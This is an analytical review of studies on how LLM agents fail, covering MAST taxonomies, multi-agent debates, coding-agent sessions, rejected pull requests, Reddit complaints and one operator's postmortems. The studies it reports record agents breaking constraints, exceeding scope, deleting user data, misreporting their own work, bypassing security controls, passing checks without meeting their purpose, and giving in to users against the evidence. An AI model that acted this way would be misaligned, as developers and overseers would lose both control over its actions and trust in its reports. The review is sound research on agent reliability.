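| | Premature termination | Stopping before meeting the objectives | 6.2% |

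### What the percentages count

These are shares of all labels, not of runs, and the difference is large. Cemri and colleagues give separate counts for 400 runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT with two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B. The LLM judge marked repeated steps in 327 of these runs (82%), but repeated steps make up only 17% of the 1,887 labels.

Counting labels also gives more weight to systems that go wrong in many ways in the same run. CodeLlama, a small model from 2023, averaged 6.9 labels per run, compared with 2.5 for Qwen. Each of CodeLlama's 200 runs therefore counted almost three times as much as a Qwen run in the published percentages.

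Some of the labels come from runs that succeeded. For ProgramDev-v2, a set of 100 small programming tasks, the dataset contains exactly 100 traces for each combination of system and model, which suggests that the researchers kept every run, whether or not it succeeded. They also compare labels on successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. Their percentages are consistent with 22 successful runs averaging about 1.0 label each and 38 failed runs averaging about 1.3. Many of the flaws that MAST records evidently did not prevent success, so a failure mode's share of the labels doesn't measure its share of the causes of failure.

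Cemri and colleagues infer from this comparison that some modes are more "fatal" than others, because unrecognised endings and withheld information appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. If the run counts above are right, their inference rests on four unrecognised endings and two cases of withheld information. By chance alone, all four unrecognised endings would fall in failed runs about 15% of the time, and both cases of withheld information about 40% of the time.

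### What the groups contain

"Inter-agent misalignment" accounts for about 32% of the labels, but not all of these failures come from poor coordination. The largest mode in the group, at 13.2 points, is a mismatch between one agent's reasoning and its own action, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Failures in the exchange between agents (withheld information, ignored input and conversation resets) add up to only 4.95%.

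A broader definition would also include task derailment, failure to ask for clarification, and agents acting outside their roles, which brings the total to about 21%. However, a single agent can also lose sight of its objective or fail to ask the user a question. Coordination breakdowns therefore account for 5% to 21% of the labels in MAST, depending on the definition.

The lower figure may be too low, because a coordination breakdown can produce symptoms that count as other modes. In the trace with the repeated failed logins, for example, a judge could mark both withheld information and repeated steps, and the extra label would reduce the actual cause's share. If a reviewer agent approves a faulty program, MAST classifies this as a verification failure, but one could also call it a failure in how the agents divided the work. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can look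 the same whether an agent withheld it, ignored it or lost it from its context.

The largest group consists mostly of repeated steps, failures to recognise when to stop, and violations of requirements that the agents had received. An earlier version of the study called this group "specification issues", and authors often cite it at about 42%. The name has led readers to mistake that figure for a measure of vague requests. The mode closest to an underspecified instruction, failure to ask for clarification, is in another group and makes up 6.8% of the labels.

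Cemri and colleagues consider poor user prompts a possible cause of disobeyed specifications. They asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and it wrote a program with a fixed list of words. It did the same when they explicitly asked for a game without a fixed word bank, so a vague prompt can't explain the second failure. Cemri and colleagues blame the way the system interprets specifications, but the example fits equally well with a model that neglects a stated requirement, which Zhao and colleagues found in 15% of failed command-line runs.

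### System design or the model?

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove these failures. They draw on research into organisations, which found that even groups of capable people can fail catastrophically if their organisation is badly structured. On this view, developers should improve the agents' roles, the order of their work and the checks on it, rather than just wait for a stronger model.

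Their comparison of MetaGPT and ChatDev supports this. Both systems used GPT-4o on the same programming tasks, so the difference in their failures must come from the systems. MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the design and misalignment groups, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. The researchers suggest that ChatDev did better on verification because it has separate testing and review phases.

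However, with the open-weight models, changing the model had a larger effect than changing the framework. Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen reduced the number of failure labels from 801 to 293 in ChatDev and from 580 to 213 in MetaGPT, a factor of 2.7 in both. Replacing ChatDev with MetaGPT reduced it by a factor of 1.4 with either model. The comparison shows that a weak model can produce many of the failures that MAST calls design issues. It does not show that the model always matters more than the framework, because CodeLlama is much weaker than Qwen.

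Cemri and colleagues also tested the argument by redesigning two systems without changing the model. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the constraints. The researchers rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, and told the reviewers to examine unusual cases specific to the task. In a separate redesign, the agents repeated the reviews until the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, up to a maximum number of rounds.

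For MathChat, they wrote a clearer prompt with a verification section. They also tried replacing the two agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, where only the verifier could end the conversation.

| Version | MathChat, GPT-4 | MathChat, GPT-4o | ChatDev, 32 small programs | ChatDev, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Improved prompts | 89.75% | 89.00% | 34.4% | 90.3% |
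| New structure | 85.50% | 88.83% | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The improvements of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points that Cemri and colleagues cite are gains of three and five tasks on the set of 32 small programs. If we treat the runs as independent, the larger gain has a sampling error of more than 20 points in either direction. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short coding problems, the same changes added less than two points.

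The MathChat results are more reliable because the researchers used 200 problems and repeated the experiment six times. The better prompt raised both models' scores by about five points. The new structure raised GPT-4o's score by a similar amount, but GPT-4's small gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.4).

These experiments show that a developer can improve a system without changing its model, but they don't show that better coordination caused the improvement. Most of the changes concern who may end the work and how thoroughly the agents check it. In their main text, Cemri and colleagues attribute the 15.6-point gain to a check against the task's overall objective, but in an appendix they attribute it to repeated reviews. Repeated reviews also give the agents more attempts at each program. Cemri and colleagues don't compare the result with the original ChatDev given the same number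 of attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

Even with the better structure, ChatDev failed 19 of the 32 tasks. Cemri and colleagues describe the improvements as insubstantial and call for broader changes, such as stronger verification and standard message formats.

### MAST on newer models

The models in the MAST study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2023 to early 2025. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies the taxonomy to newer models. Three of MAST's authors took part, so the study extends their earlier work and is not an independent replication.

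The 310 traces come from ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations tasks. The agent investigates faults in Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines, and lists the likely causes. Its score is recall, the share of the true causes that it listed.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Mean recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed trace | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
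| Traces with lost conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

Mean recall was six times as high with Gemini 3 Flash as with GPT-OSS-120B, although both ran in an agent built with OpenAI's Codex. This is further evidence against treating the model as secondary to the system's design. Sebin and colleagues also found that the models failed in different ways. Gemini often found the right signals but stopped without checking its conclusion. Kimi K2 either stopped too early or went on too long, and in about a quarter of its failed runs it abandoned the incident to debug its own investigation scripts. GPT-OSS-120B sometimes lost track of the alerts it was supposed to investigate.

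A mismatch between reasoning and action appeared in 92% of Kimi K2's failed runs and 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces. MAST classes this mismatch as inter-agent misalignment, so nearly all of these runs fall into that group. But Sebin and colleagues refer to "an SRE agent" (site reliability engineering) and do not mention a second agent. They say the misalignment group covers exchanges with the environment as well as with other agents. If only one agent was at work, none of these failures was a coordination breakdown.

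Sebin and colleagues try to separate harmful flaws from harmless ones by comparing successful and failed runs. Repeated steps occurred in more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. This makes sense, since an engineer may check the same measurement several times to see whether a service has recovered. The finding casts doubt on treating step repetition, MAST's most common mode, as a cause of failure in every setting. The classification is less clear for other modes. They name incorrect verification as the strongest predictor of failure but later list it among the flaws from which agents can recover, and they do the same with reasoning–action mismatches.

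### Debates that end in a wrong answer

Coordination should matter most in systems whose agents do little except discuss. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues examined debates between three, five or seven agents on questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other fields, as well as coding tasks. In most tasks, each agent first answers alone and states its confidence. It then sees the other agents' answers, confidence and explanations, and may revise its own. The debate ends when the agents agree. If they still disagree after five rounds, a moderator chooses an answer.

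Language models labelled the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. Since each debate can receive several labels, two kinds of percentage are possible:

| Category | What went wrong | Share of failed debates | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery or correction | The group did not correct an error or keep the better answer | 94.9% | 33.8% |
| Consensus or decision | It agreed too early, or kept changing its answer | 83.4% | 27.5% |
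| Coordination or orchestration | Roles, rules or the moderator contributed to the failure | 53.0% | 12.3% |
| Use of tools or evidence | Agents did not find, share or use evidence properly | 44.5% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning or understanding | An agent misread the question or reasoned badly | 43.3% | 11.9% |
| Communication or deliberation | Agents did not respond properly to one another's arguments | 14.2% | 3.2% |

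Pitre and colleagues conclude that recovery and consensus problems dominate, and that isolated first-round mistakes matter less. Among 500 debates that reached the right answer, 91% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but recovery failures occurred in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that single agents made errors in successful runs but usually recovered from them.

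The 94.9% is partly a result of the definition, since a debate that runs for several rounds and ends in a wrong answer has almost necessarily failed to correct an error. The two sets of labels also came from different instructions. For failed debates, the labeling model was told about the failure and asked to explain it, while for successful ones it was asked to look for errors without being told the outcome. Communication errors were more common in the successful debates (35% against 18%), which Pitre and colleagues attribute mainly to the instructions. They therefore interpret only large differences.

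Their record of how answers changed gives a better estimate of the harm done by poor coordination, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the cause. The record covers the six datasets that have no coding tasks.

| Majority in the first round | Final answer | Share of debates |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 35.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 20.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40.6% |

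About 92% of the failed debates began with a wrong majority. Groups seldom abandoned a right answer that most members held, and discussion corrected a wrong majority about a third of the time.

In 13.5% of all debates, or roughly 31% of the failures, a minority started with the right answer but the group ended with a wrong one. Adding the cases in which the majority started with the right answer and then changed it raises the share of failures to about 39%. These are coordination breakdowns in a strict sense, because the group had the right answer and didn't keep it. In the other 60% or so of failures, the agents apparently all started with wrong answers. Better discussion might still have led them to the right one, but their first mistakes were individual.

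The share of debates in which a minority with the right answer lost rose from 11% with three agents to 18% with seven. Part of this increase is expected, because a larger group is more likely to include an agent with the right answer. But the share in which such a minority prevailed fell from 8% to 2.5%. The agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to whom to believe. It rose more during debates that ended in a wrong answer than in those that ended in a right one, and reached an average of 89% in the final round.

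Pitre and colleagues also compared setups that differed in only one respect, on the same questions. Letting the agents retrieve evidence reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require facts from several documents. Increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect on failures. Adding a supervisor made the group switch between answers less often but did not reduce failures overall, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. In these debates, access to information mattered far more than team organisation, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that structure matters most.

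Poor information sharing was one of the rarest labels, appearing in only 29 of the 3,211 debates, largely because the format shows every agent the others' answers and explanations. Agents that divide the work and hold different facts, such as a team of coding agents, have more information that they could fail to share. The models tested, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-OSS-120B, were also much less capable than the best models of 2026.

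### Whether one taxonomy fits every system

The mix of failures may also depend on how agents are connected. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 851 of the MAST traces and found that failure modes differ between communication structures by far more than chance would explain. ChatDev passes work from one stage to the next, Magentic-One has a central agent that directs the others, and MetaGPT's agents read from a shared pool of messages. But each system has only one structure in these traces, so the differences could also come from the tasks, prompts or models. Liu and colleagues also define several MAST codes differently from the original study, so their account of which structure leads to which failure should be read with caution.

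They tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.4, would reproduce the original labels when given the original judge's instructions. Its F1 score averaged 0.36 across the 14 modes. F1 combines the share of a judge's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The average counts rare modes as much as common ones, and the labels used as the standard came from another language model. Even so, a different judge could evidently have produced quite different percentages from the same traces.

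Some of the researchers who created MAST now argue that developers need a separate taxonomy for each system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, a method in which language models read a system's traces and propose failure codes at three levels: the system as a whole, the roles within it, and the subject matter. Four models then label traces that weren't used to create the codes. If their mean kappa is below 0.75, the method revises the taxonomy and tests it again.

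The researchers generated taxonomies for six domains and measured the overlap between each pair as the number of shared codes divided by the number of distinct codes in the two combined. The average overlap was 0.14, about the same as for two lists of 20 codes that share five. When the researchers compared only broad families of failure, such as loops and format violations, the overlap rose to 0.50. The low overlap between detailed codes could partly reflect different names for similar failures. Comparing two taxonomies generated from the same system would provide a useful baseline.

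There is better evidence that taxonomies built for a particular set of traces describe failures more accurately. On 117 traces that experts had already annotated, a panel of models agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.68 when it used AdaMAST's codes and 0.52 when it used the categories designed by hand for those traces. This agreement is on broad areas of failure, not individual codes.

The practical advantage over MAST is smaller. In one experiment, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues had SWE-agent, a coding agent, check its work for known failures before submitting it. The agent solved 25 of 50 tasks without these checks, 30 with free-form self-criticism, 34 with MAST's fixed list and 35 with a list tailored to it. Claude Code succeeded in 70.7% of 150 sessions with its tailored list and 67.3% with MAST, a difference of five sessions. A general list seems to provide most of the benefit when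 an agent checks its own work.

The tailored taxonomies also show that the share of role-related failures varies with the system. AdaMAST produced 25 codes for a team of agents that solved programming problems, 13 of them role-specific, but it produced no role-specific codes for a simpler pair of solver and verifier on mathematics questions. In another experiment, an automated search repeatedly redesigned a system for olympiad problems and added new roles. The system solved more problems, but role-specific failures rose from 40% to 47% of detected failures.

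## What goes wrong when people use agents for their own work?

Outside benchmarks, people often start with a rough request, add requirements as they see results, and judge the outcome themselves. An agent can therefore fail its user even when its code works, for example by changing files the user wanted to leave alone.

Tang and colleagues studied such failures in 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, from 1,639 public software projects. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. The agent worked inside a code editor such as Cursor in about 60% of them, and through a command line, as Claude Code does, in the rest.

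### What developers complain about

GPT-5.4 read each session and listed possible episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's work, with supporting quotations. In a second pass, the model discarded 46% of these candidates because the quotations did not support them. In about a third of the discarded candidates, it had claimed that the agent never carried out an action that the chat log might not have shown. GPT-5.4 then labelled symptoms and causes separately for the remaining 16,118 episodes.

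| Symptom | What the agent did | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke an explicit constraint set by the developer | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong interpretation of the request | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misreported the status of its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
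| Wrong diagnosis | Misread the code or the state of the system | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Overreach | Went beyond the stated scope | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Execution error | Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Other | None of the above | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

| Cause | What it covers | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | Not following a clearly received instruction | 36.5% | 30.0% | 48.5% |
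| Cannot determine | The log does not reveal the cause | 26.9% | 29.0% | 22.9% |
| Underspecified instruction | An ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent request | 15.4% | 17.7% | 11.2% |
| Premature action | Acting before looking at enough of the project | 11.1% | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| Scope overreach | Choosing to do more than the developer asked | 9.5% | 10.7% | 7.3% |
| Context loss | Not carrying earlier context forward | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
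| Default-driven override | Following a default habit against a stated preference | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

The most common cause was "instruction-following failure", a label the judge used when an agent ignored a clear instruction and no other label explained why. The label therefore doesn't explain what went wrong after the agent received the instruction. About 74% of the constraint violations received this label. In one case, a developer asked for a minimal change to let a database column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow.

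The judge also applied the label to cases where the instruction was less clear. In one session, a developer wanted users to log in without a password. The agent's changes to the cloud configuration replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed existing data. After the developer complained, the agent made further changes that would have deleted the accounts again. The judge labelled the episode as a failure to follow a clear instruction, but none of the quoted messages from before the first deletion contains an instruction to preserve the accounts. The label fits the second attempt, but the first might equally be labelled a premature action.

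Instruction-following failure, context loss and default-driven override together account for about 43% of episodes, or slightly less if some episodes have two of these labels. In most of these episodes, the developer had apparently already told the agent what it needed to know. The total is uncertain because the judge's cause labels matched the experts' in only 72% of test episodes.

The 4.3% figure for context loss may be too low. The judge assigned causes from a short description and a few quoted messages, which often can't show whether an agent had lost an instruction or had ignored one it still had. Some of the instruction-following failures could therefore be cases of context loss.

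None of the study's categories of causes is an environment failure, so the study doesn't show how often a broken service or a changed interface caused problems. When the environment did play a part, the judge still attributed the problem to the agent. In one session, an agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell, a Windows command line, did not accept. The judge recorded this as an execution error caused by the agent's default habits.

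The study misses mistakes that developers fix without comment, which also affects the symptom shares. Tang and colleagues note that these mistakes are more likely to be small coding errors than broken constraints, so constraint violations may have a larger lead in the table than they would if every mistake were counted.

Most episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust in the agent. About 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. Only 9% of episodes had a resolution visible in the log. In more than 90% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, so the developers' supervision partly explains the low level of damage.

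### How misread intent overlaps with vague requests

About 30% of episodes involved misread intent (27.0%), an underspecified instruction (15.4%), or both. The two shares come from different tables and can't be added, because many episodes count towards both. Tang and colleagues attribute 44.1% of the misread-intent episodes to an underspecified instruction. That is about 12% of all episodes, or roughly three-quarters of those with an underspecified instruction.

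Under the judge's instructions, an episode counts as misread intent if the request left room for interpretation and the agent filled the gap incorrectly. The definition of an underspecified instruction is almost the same. If the judge had followed both definitions closely, it should have named an underspecified instruction as the cause of most misread-intent episodes. The 44.1% suggests that the judge often used the misread-intent label for requests that were reasonably clear.

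In one episode, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. The developer had asked for an explanation, and the request was not missing any details. The judge labelled the episode as both misread intent and overreach, and gave scope overreach as the cause. In 39% of overreach episodes, the agent had also misread the developer's intent.

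*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tested the effect of incomplete requests experimentally. It replaced the full instructions for existing coding tasks with a simulated user, who gave only some of the requirements at first and revealed the rest during the conversation. This roughly halved the success rates of the strongest models, even though the final checks were the same. The simulated user also criticised the work and asked for revisions, so missing information may account for only part of the drop.

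The result is compatible with the 15.4% from real sessions because the two figures measure different things. A real developer can supply a missing detail without complaining, and Tang and colleagues would then record no failure. Their 15.4% is a share of complaints, and it doesn't measure how much better agents would do with complete instructions.

### Editor and command-line sessions

Constraint violations make up almost half of the episodes in command-line sessions and about a third in editor sessions. Faulty implementations are more common in editor sessions (22.9%, compared with 8.5% in command-line sessions), as are underspecified instructions.

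But editor sessions had more episodes overall, with 13.2 per 100 developer messages against 5.1 on the command line. By a rough calculation from these averages, constraint violations occurred about 4.3 times per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 times on the command line. They made up a larger share of command-line episodes mainly because the other kinds of failure were much rarer there. Faulty implementations, for example, occurred about 3.0 times per 100 messages in editors and 0.4 times on the command line.

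Much of this difference may come from how people work. Editor users tend to work closely with the agent and see each change as it happens, while command-line users more often delegate a larger job. One command-line message can start much more work, so a lower rate per message does not mean a lower rate per task.

When command-line agents did cause damage, it extended beyond the code more often than damage by editor agents. About 31% of damaging command-line episodes affected the state of the project, such as through a commit to the wrong branch, and 8% affected external systems. For damaging editor episodes, the figures were 13% and 2%.

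The two groups also used different agents for different tasks. Most command-line sessions came from Claude Code, while many of the editor logs did not record the agent. To rule out differences between their two data sources as the explanation, Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison within the larger source. Constraint violations were still more common on the command line (44.8% against 32.3%), and faulty implementations were still less common (11.7% against 22.9%). This check can't separate the effect of the interface from that of the agent.

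### How often users interrupt or correct an agent

About a quarter of the sessions came from the first release of a dataset that developers contribute to by publishing their logs. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues describe the dataset in *SWE-chat* (2026) and have continued to expand it. The dataset first appeared in April 2026 and by September had grown to almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 user prompts.

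Users of Claude Code stepped in on about half of all turns, interrupting the agent in 4.5% and pushing back after it had finished in another 45.7%. In the April data, the figures were about 5% and 41%. Claude Code asked the user for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this measure with a tool that presents the user with structured questions. If they counted only uses of that tool, they would have missed questions the agent asked in ordinary text.

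The 45.7% is far higher than the 0.051 episodes per message in command-line sessions, although many of those sessions come from the same source. This is probably mainly because the studies define pushback differently. Baumann and colleagues also count messages that supply missing information or change the approach as corrections, though these may be a normal part of working together. A developer may also send several messages about one problem, and the second pass by GPT-5.4 removed many weak cases from the command-line count. The 45.7% therefore measures how often people steer an agent, and only some of that steering responds to a mistake.

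Some interruptions are routine. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to leave planning mode, an action that makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. These users had probably read the plan and wanted to change it before the agent edited any files.

A language model gave 87.5% of the sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100, so frequent correction often accompanied an acceptable result. This figure is probably too high, because the tool saves a session only when the developer commits work from it, and the data therefore omit sessions in which the developer gave up and discarded everything. Among the 50 lowest-rated sessions, the most common problems were interruptions that ended the session early and work unrelated to the request.

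### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Some agents submit their work directly to a project as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers can merge or close. Two studies used a collection of 33,596 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code to examine why maintainers did not merge some of them. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* that maintainers merged 71% of the collection. The researchers sampled 600 rejected pull requests of all types, of which 562 were still accessible.

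*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers only bug fixes. Maintainers merged 65% of these, and the researchers annotated 326 that were closed without merging. The table groups similar categories from the two studies.

| Reason | All types (562) | Bug fixes (326) |
|---|---|---|
| No review, an unfinished review, or inactivity | 40.6% | 19.3% |
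| Another pull request did the same work | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Failed tests, build or deployment | 17.6% | 23.3% |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 6.0% | 15.3% |
| Unwanted, obsolete or rejected after review | 4.3% | 12.9% |
| Agent did not follow the reviewer's instructions | 1.6% | no such category |
| Other or unexplained | 4.6% | 7.1% |

Problems with the code account for about 24% of rejections in the broader sample and 39% of rejections among the bug fixes. In the other cases, the code may have been sound. A maintainer may have ignored a good fix, or two people may have asked agents to solve the same problem. An agent could avoid some duplicates by checking for existing work, but neither study establishes how often that would have helped.

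These categories are mostly symptoms, since a test could fail because the agent misunderstood the issue, skipped a check or lacked the necessary knowledge. The reasons for closure also vary greatly between agents. In the sample of bug fixes, Codex accounted for 50 of the 59 closures due to test failures, and Devin for 27 of the 30 due to inactivity. (Some of the counts by agent that Alam and colleagues publish do not match their totals, but these two do.) A different mix of agents would therefore have changed each category's overall share.

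Only 9 of the 562 pull requests failed because the agent did not follow a reviewer's instructions, while 38% of the chat episodes contain constraint violations. These figures need not conflict. A developer chatting with an agent can state many constraints and correct violations before submitting anything, whereas more than 40% of the pull requests in the broader sample never received instructions from a reviewer. Ehsani and colleagues also gave each pull request only one reason for failure, so a violation that led to a failed test could count as a test failure.

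### Complaints on Reddit

Session logs show only what developers wrote to the agent. To study what users told one another, Mittal, Neville and colleagues at Microsoft and the Georgia Institute of Technology collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. From these posts they developed MANDATE, a taxonomy of 23 failure categories in seven groups (*Babysitting AI Agents*, 2026).

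The researchers counted a failure when an agent carried out a task in a way that departed from the user's expectations. They excluded outages, slow service and pure limits of capability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. GPT-5.1 found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a test against human labels, it was usually right when it reported a failure but missed about a third of the failures.

| Group | Main categories | Share of instances |
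|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Running on without progress (15.4%), wasting resources (9.1%), stopping early (4.5%) | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Violating an instruction (13.0%), departing from the agreed plan (11.5%) | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Misreporting its own actions (10.3%), or the state of its environment (3.2%) | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | Expanding the task (7.5%), acting without asking (4.2%) | 15.7% |
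| Social norms | Overconfidence (3.6%), giving in to the user against the evidence (1.4%) | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Revealing private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passing a check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% |

These percentages are shares of what people chose to post about. Users are more likely to post about something damaging, annoying or unusual than a routine mistake, so the percentages aren't estimates of how common each failure is.

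Mittal and colleagues tested this with a survey of 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and said whether they had experienced each kind of failure. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category.

| Failure | Share of Reddit instances | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
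| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Overconfidence | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passing a check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

Exposure of information appears almost twice as often on Reddit as excessive flattery or apology, but only one participant had experienced it. Across all 23 categories, the rank correlation between the Reddit counts and the survey was 0.03, where 1 would mean that both put the categories in the same order and 0 that the orders are unrelated. With so few categories, this result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.4 in either direction.

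The survey is also an imperfect standard. It recorded whether a participant had ever experienced a failure, so a daily problem counts the same as one that happened once. Still, its results mean that the Reddit shares can't be used as prevalence estimates without other evidence. Before showing participants the scenarios, the researchers asked them to describe a failure, and only 36 gave a specific example that fitted the definition. Those answers covered 14 categories, and how often each category came up also had no relation to the scenario results.

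Participants also expected the most serious failures, including bypassed security controls and false reports of completed actions, to be the hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). If they are right, complaint counts from either Reddit or chat logs will tend to understate some of the most harmful failures.

### Two trends that seem to conflict

Between February 2025 and April 2026, constraint violations grew as a share of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' coding sessions, while the shares of faulty implementations, wrong diagnoses and overreach fell. The rise in constraint violations was statistically significant in both editor and command-line sessions. The share of inaccurate self-reporting also grew overall, but the rise was not significant in either setting alone.

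The Reddit reports showed the opposite trend. Adherence failures fell from 31.4% of instances in January 2025 to 20.7% in June 2026, while termination and resource failures rose, though less steadily.

Both results are shares, and a share can rise while the number of failures falls. The two studies also leave out different things. The session labels include coding errors but have no category for agents that run on or cost too much. The Reddit study includes runaway and costly runs but excludes failures to solve a coding problem. The following invented numbers show how the same change could produce both trends:

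| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Violated instructions | 40 | 30 |
| Coding errors | 40 | 15 |
| Runaway or costly runs | 20 | 40 |
| Violated instructions as a share, without runaway runs | 50% | 67% |
| Violated instructions as a share, without coding errors | 67% | 43% |

In this example, agents violate instructions less often in the later period. Violations still make up a larger share of the count that includes coding errors, because coding errors fall even faster. They make up a smaller share of the count that includes runaway runs, because runaway runs become more common.

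There is some evidence that failures per message did fall. In the coding sessions, the fitted rate for all episodes declines by about 0.12 per developer message over the period. Part of this decline comes from command-line sessions, which became more common towards the end and average 0.08 fewer episodes per message than editor sessions. Because that difference is smaller than the decline, even a complete switch from editors to the command line would probably not explain all of it.

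*SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that turns real coding sessions into tasks with a simulated user, also found that agents with better results needed less correction. It compares agents but does not follow the same users over time. Finding out whether constraint violations have become rarer would require the monthly rate of violations per message, measured separately for editor and command-line sessions.

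The studies also define their categories differently. If an agent keeps asking for confirmation after a developer has told it to stop, the session study counts this as a constraint violation, while MANDATE has a separate category for unnecessary questions under autonomy boundaries. Unauthorised actions can likewise count as constraint violations or fall under autonomy boundaries. The adherence group in the Reddit data includes overcomplicated plans, which need not violate any stated constraint. A rise in some constraint violations could therefore leave the adherence group unchanged.

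Users may also have changed their behaviour. In the survey, changing the agent's instructions was the most common long-term remedy, at 36% of the suggestions from people who had experienced a failure. Developers who write more rules give the agent more rules to break, and their objections appear in the session logs. On Reddit, people may stop posting about a familiar problem even if it still occurs.

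Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents have become better at following instructions, so people delegate larger tasks, where wasted time and money matter more. Baumann and colleagues' coding logs provide some evidence that people are delegating larger tasks. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. But the number of projects in the dataset more than tripled between April and September, so some of the increase may come from new contributors who already worked this way.

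## What do operators' incident records and bug reports add?

A chat log or benchmark trace usually covers one run, but some faults arise between runs or in the software around the agent. For example, a scheduled job may never start, a server may restart and lose a conversation, or a library update may break an agent that worked the day before. Operators reconstruct such incidents in postmortems, and developers report faults in shared agent software as issues on sites such as GitHub. Public databases collect incidents that the press has covered.

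### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures in a personal assistant that Wu designed and operates. The assistant runs on a single Mac and exchanges messages with its user through WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs gather information, summarise it with language models and send out the results.

The study covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which the system was failing while every automated check still reported success. It includes only incidents with a complete postmortem. Wu sorted them by how the error went unnoticed.

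| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or platform quirk | 1 | A messaging app folded messages longer than about 4,000 characters |
| Mismatch between design and reality | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | The operator saw only "HTTP 502" when a provider's free quota had run out |
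| Fabrication from bad input | 4 | A model wrote about a crisis that never happened |
| Omitted step or blind spot in diagnosis | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Wu also lists six smaller events under the first class.

The invented crisis began with one malformed character in text from the web. Every night, a job goes through about 290 notes in groups, uses a language model to pick out important signals from each group, and then uses a model to combine the results. The malformed character caused an error while the program was writing a request to the model, so the request arrived incomplete and the server rejected it with an HTTP 400 error. The program's logging function then printed this error to the same channel as the program's results, so the next step stored the error messages as if they were signals from the notes.

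When the model had to find a common theme in this material, it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models). The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest. All tests passed and no monitor raised an alarm, so the false analysis was the only visible sign of trouble. Wu added several safeguards, the most important of which was sending log messages to a separate channel.

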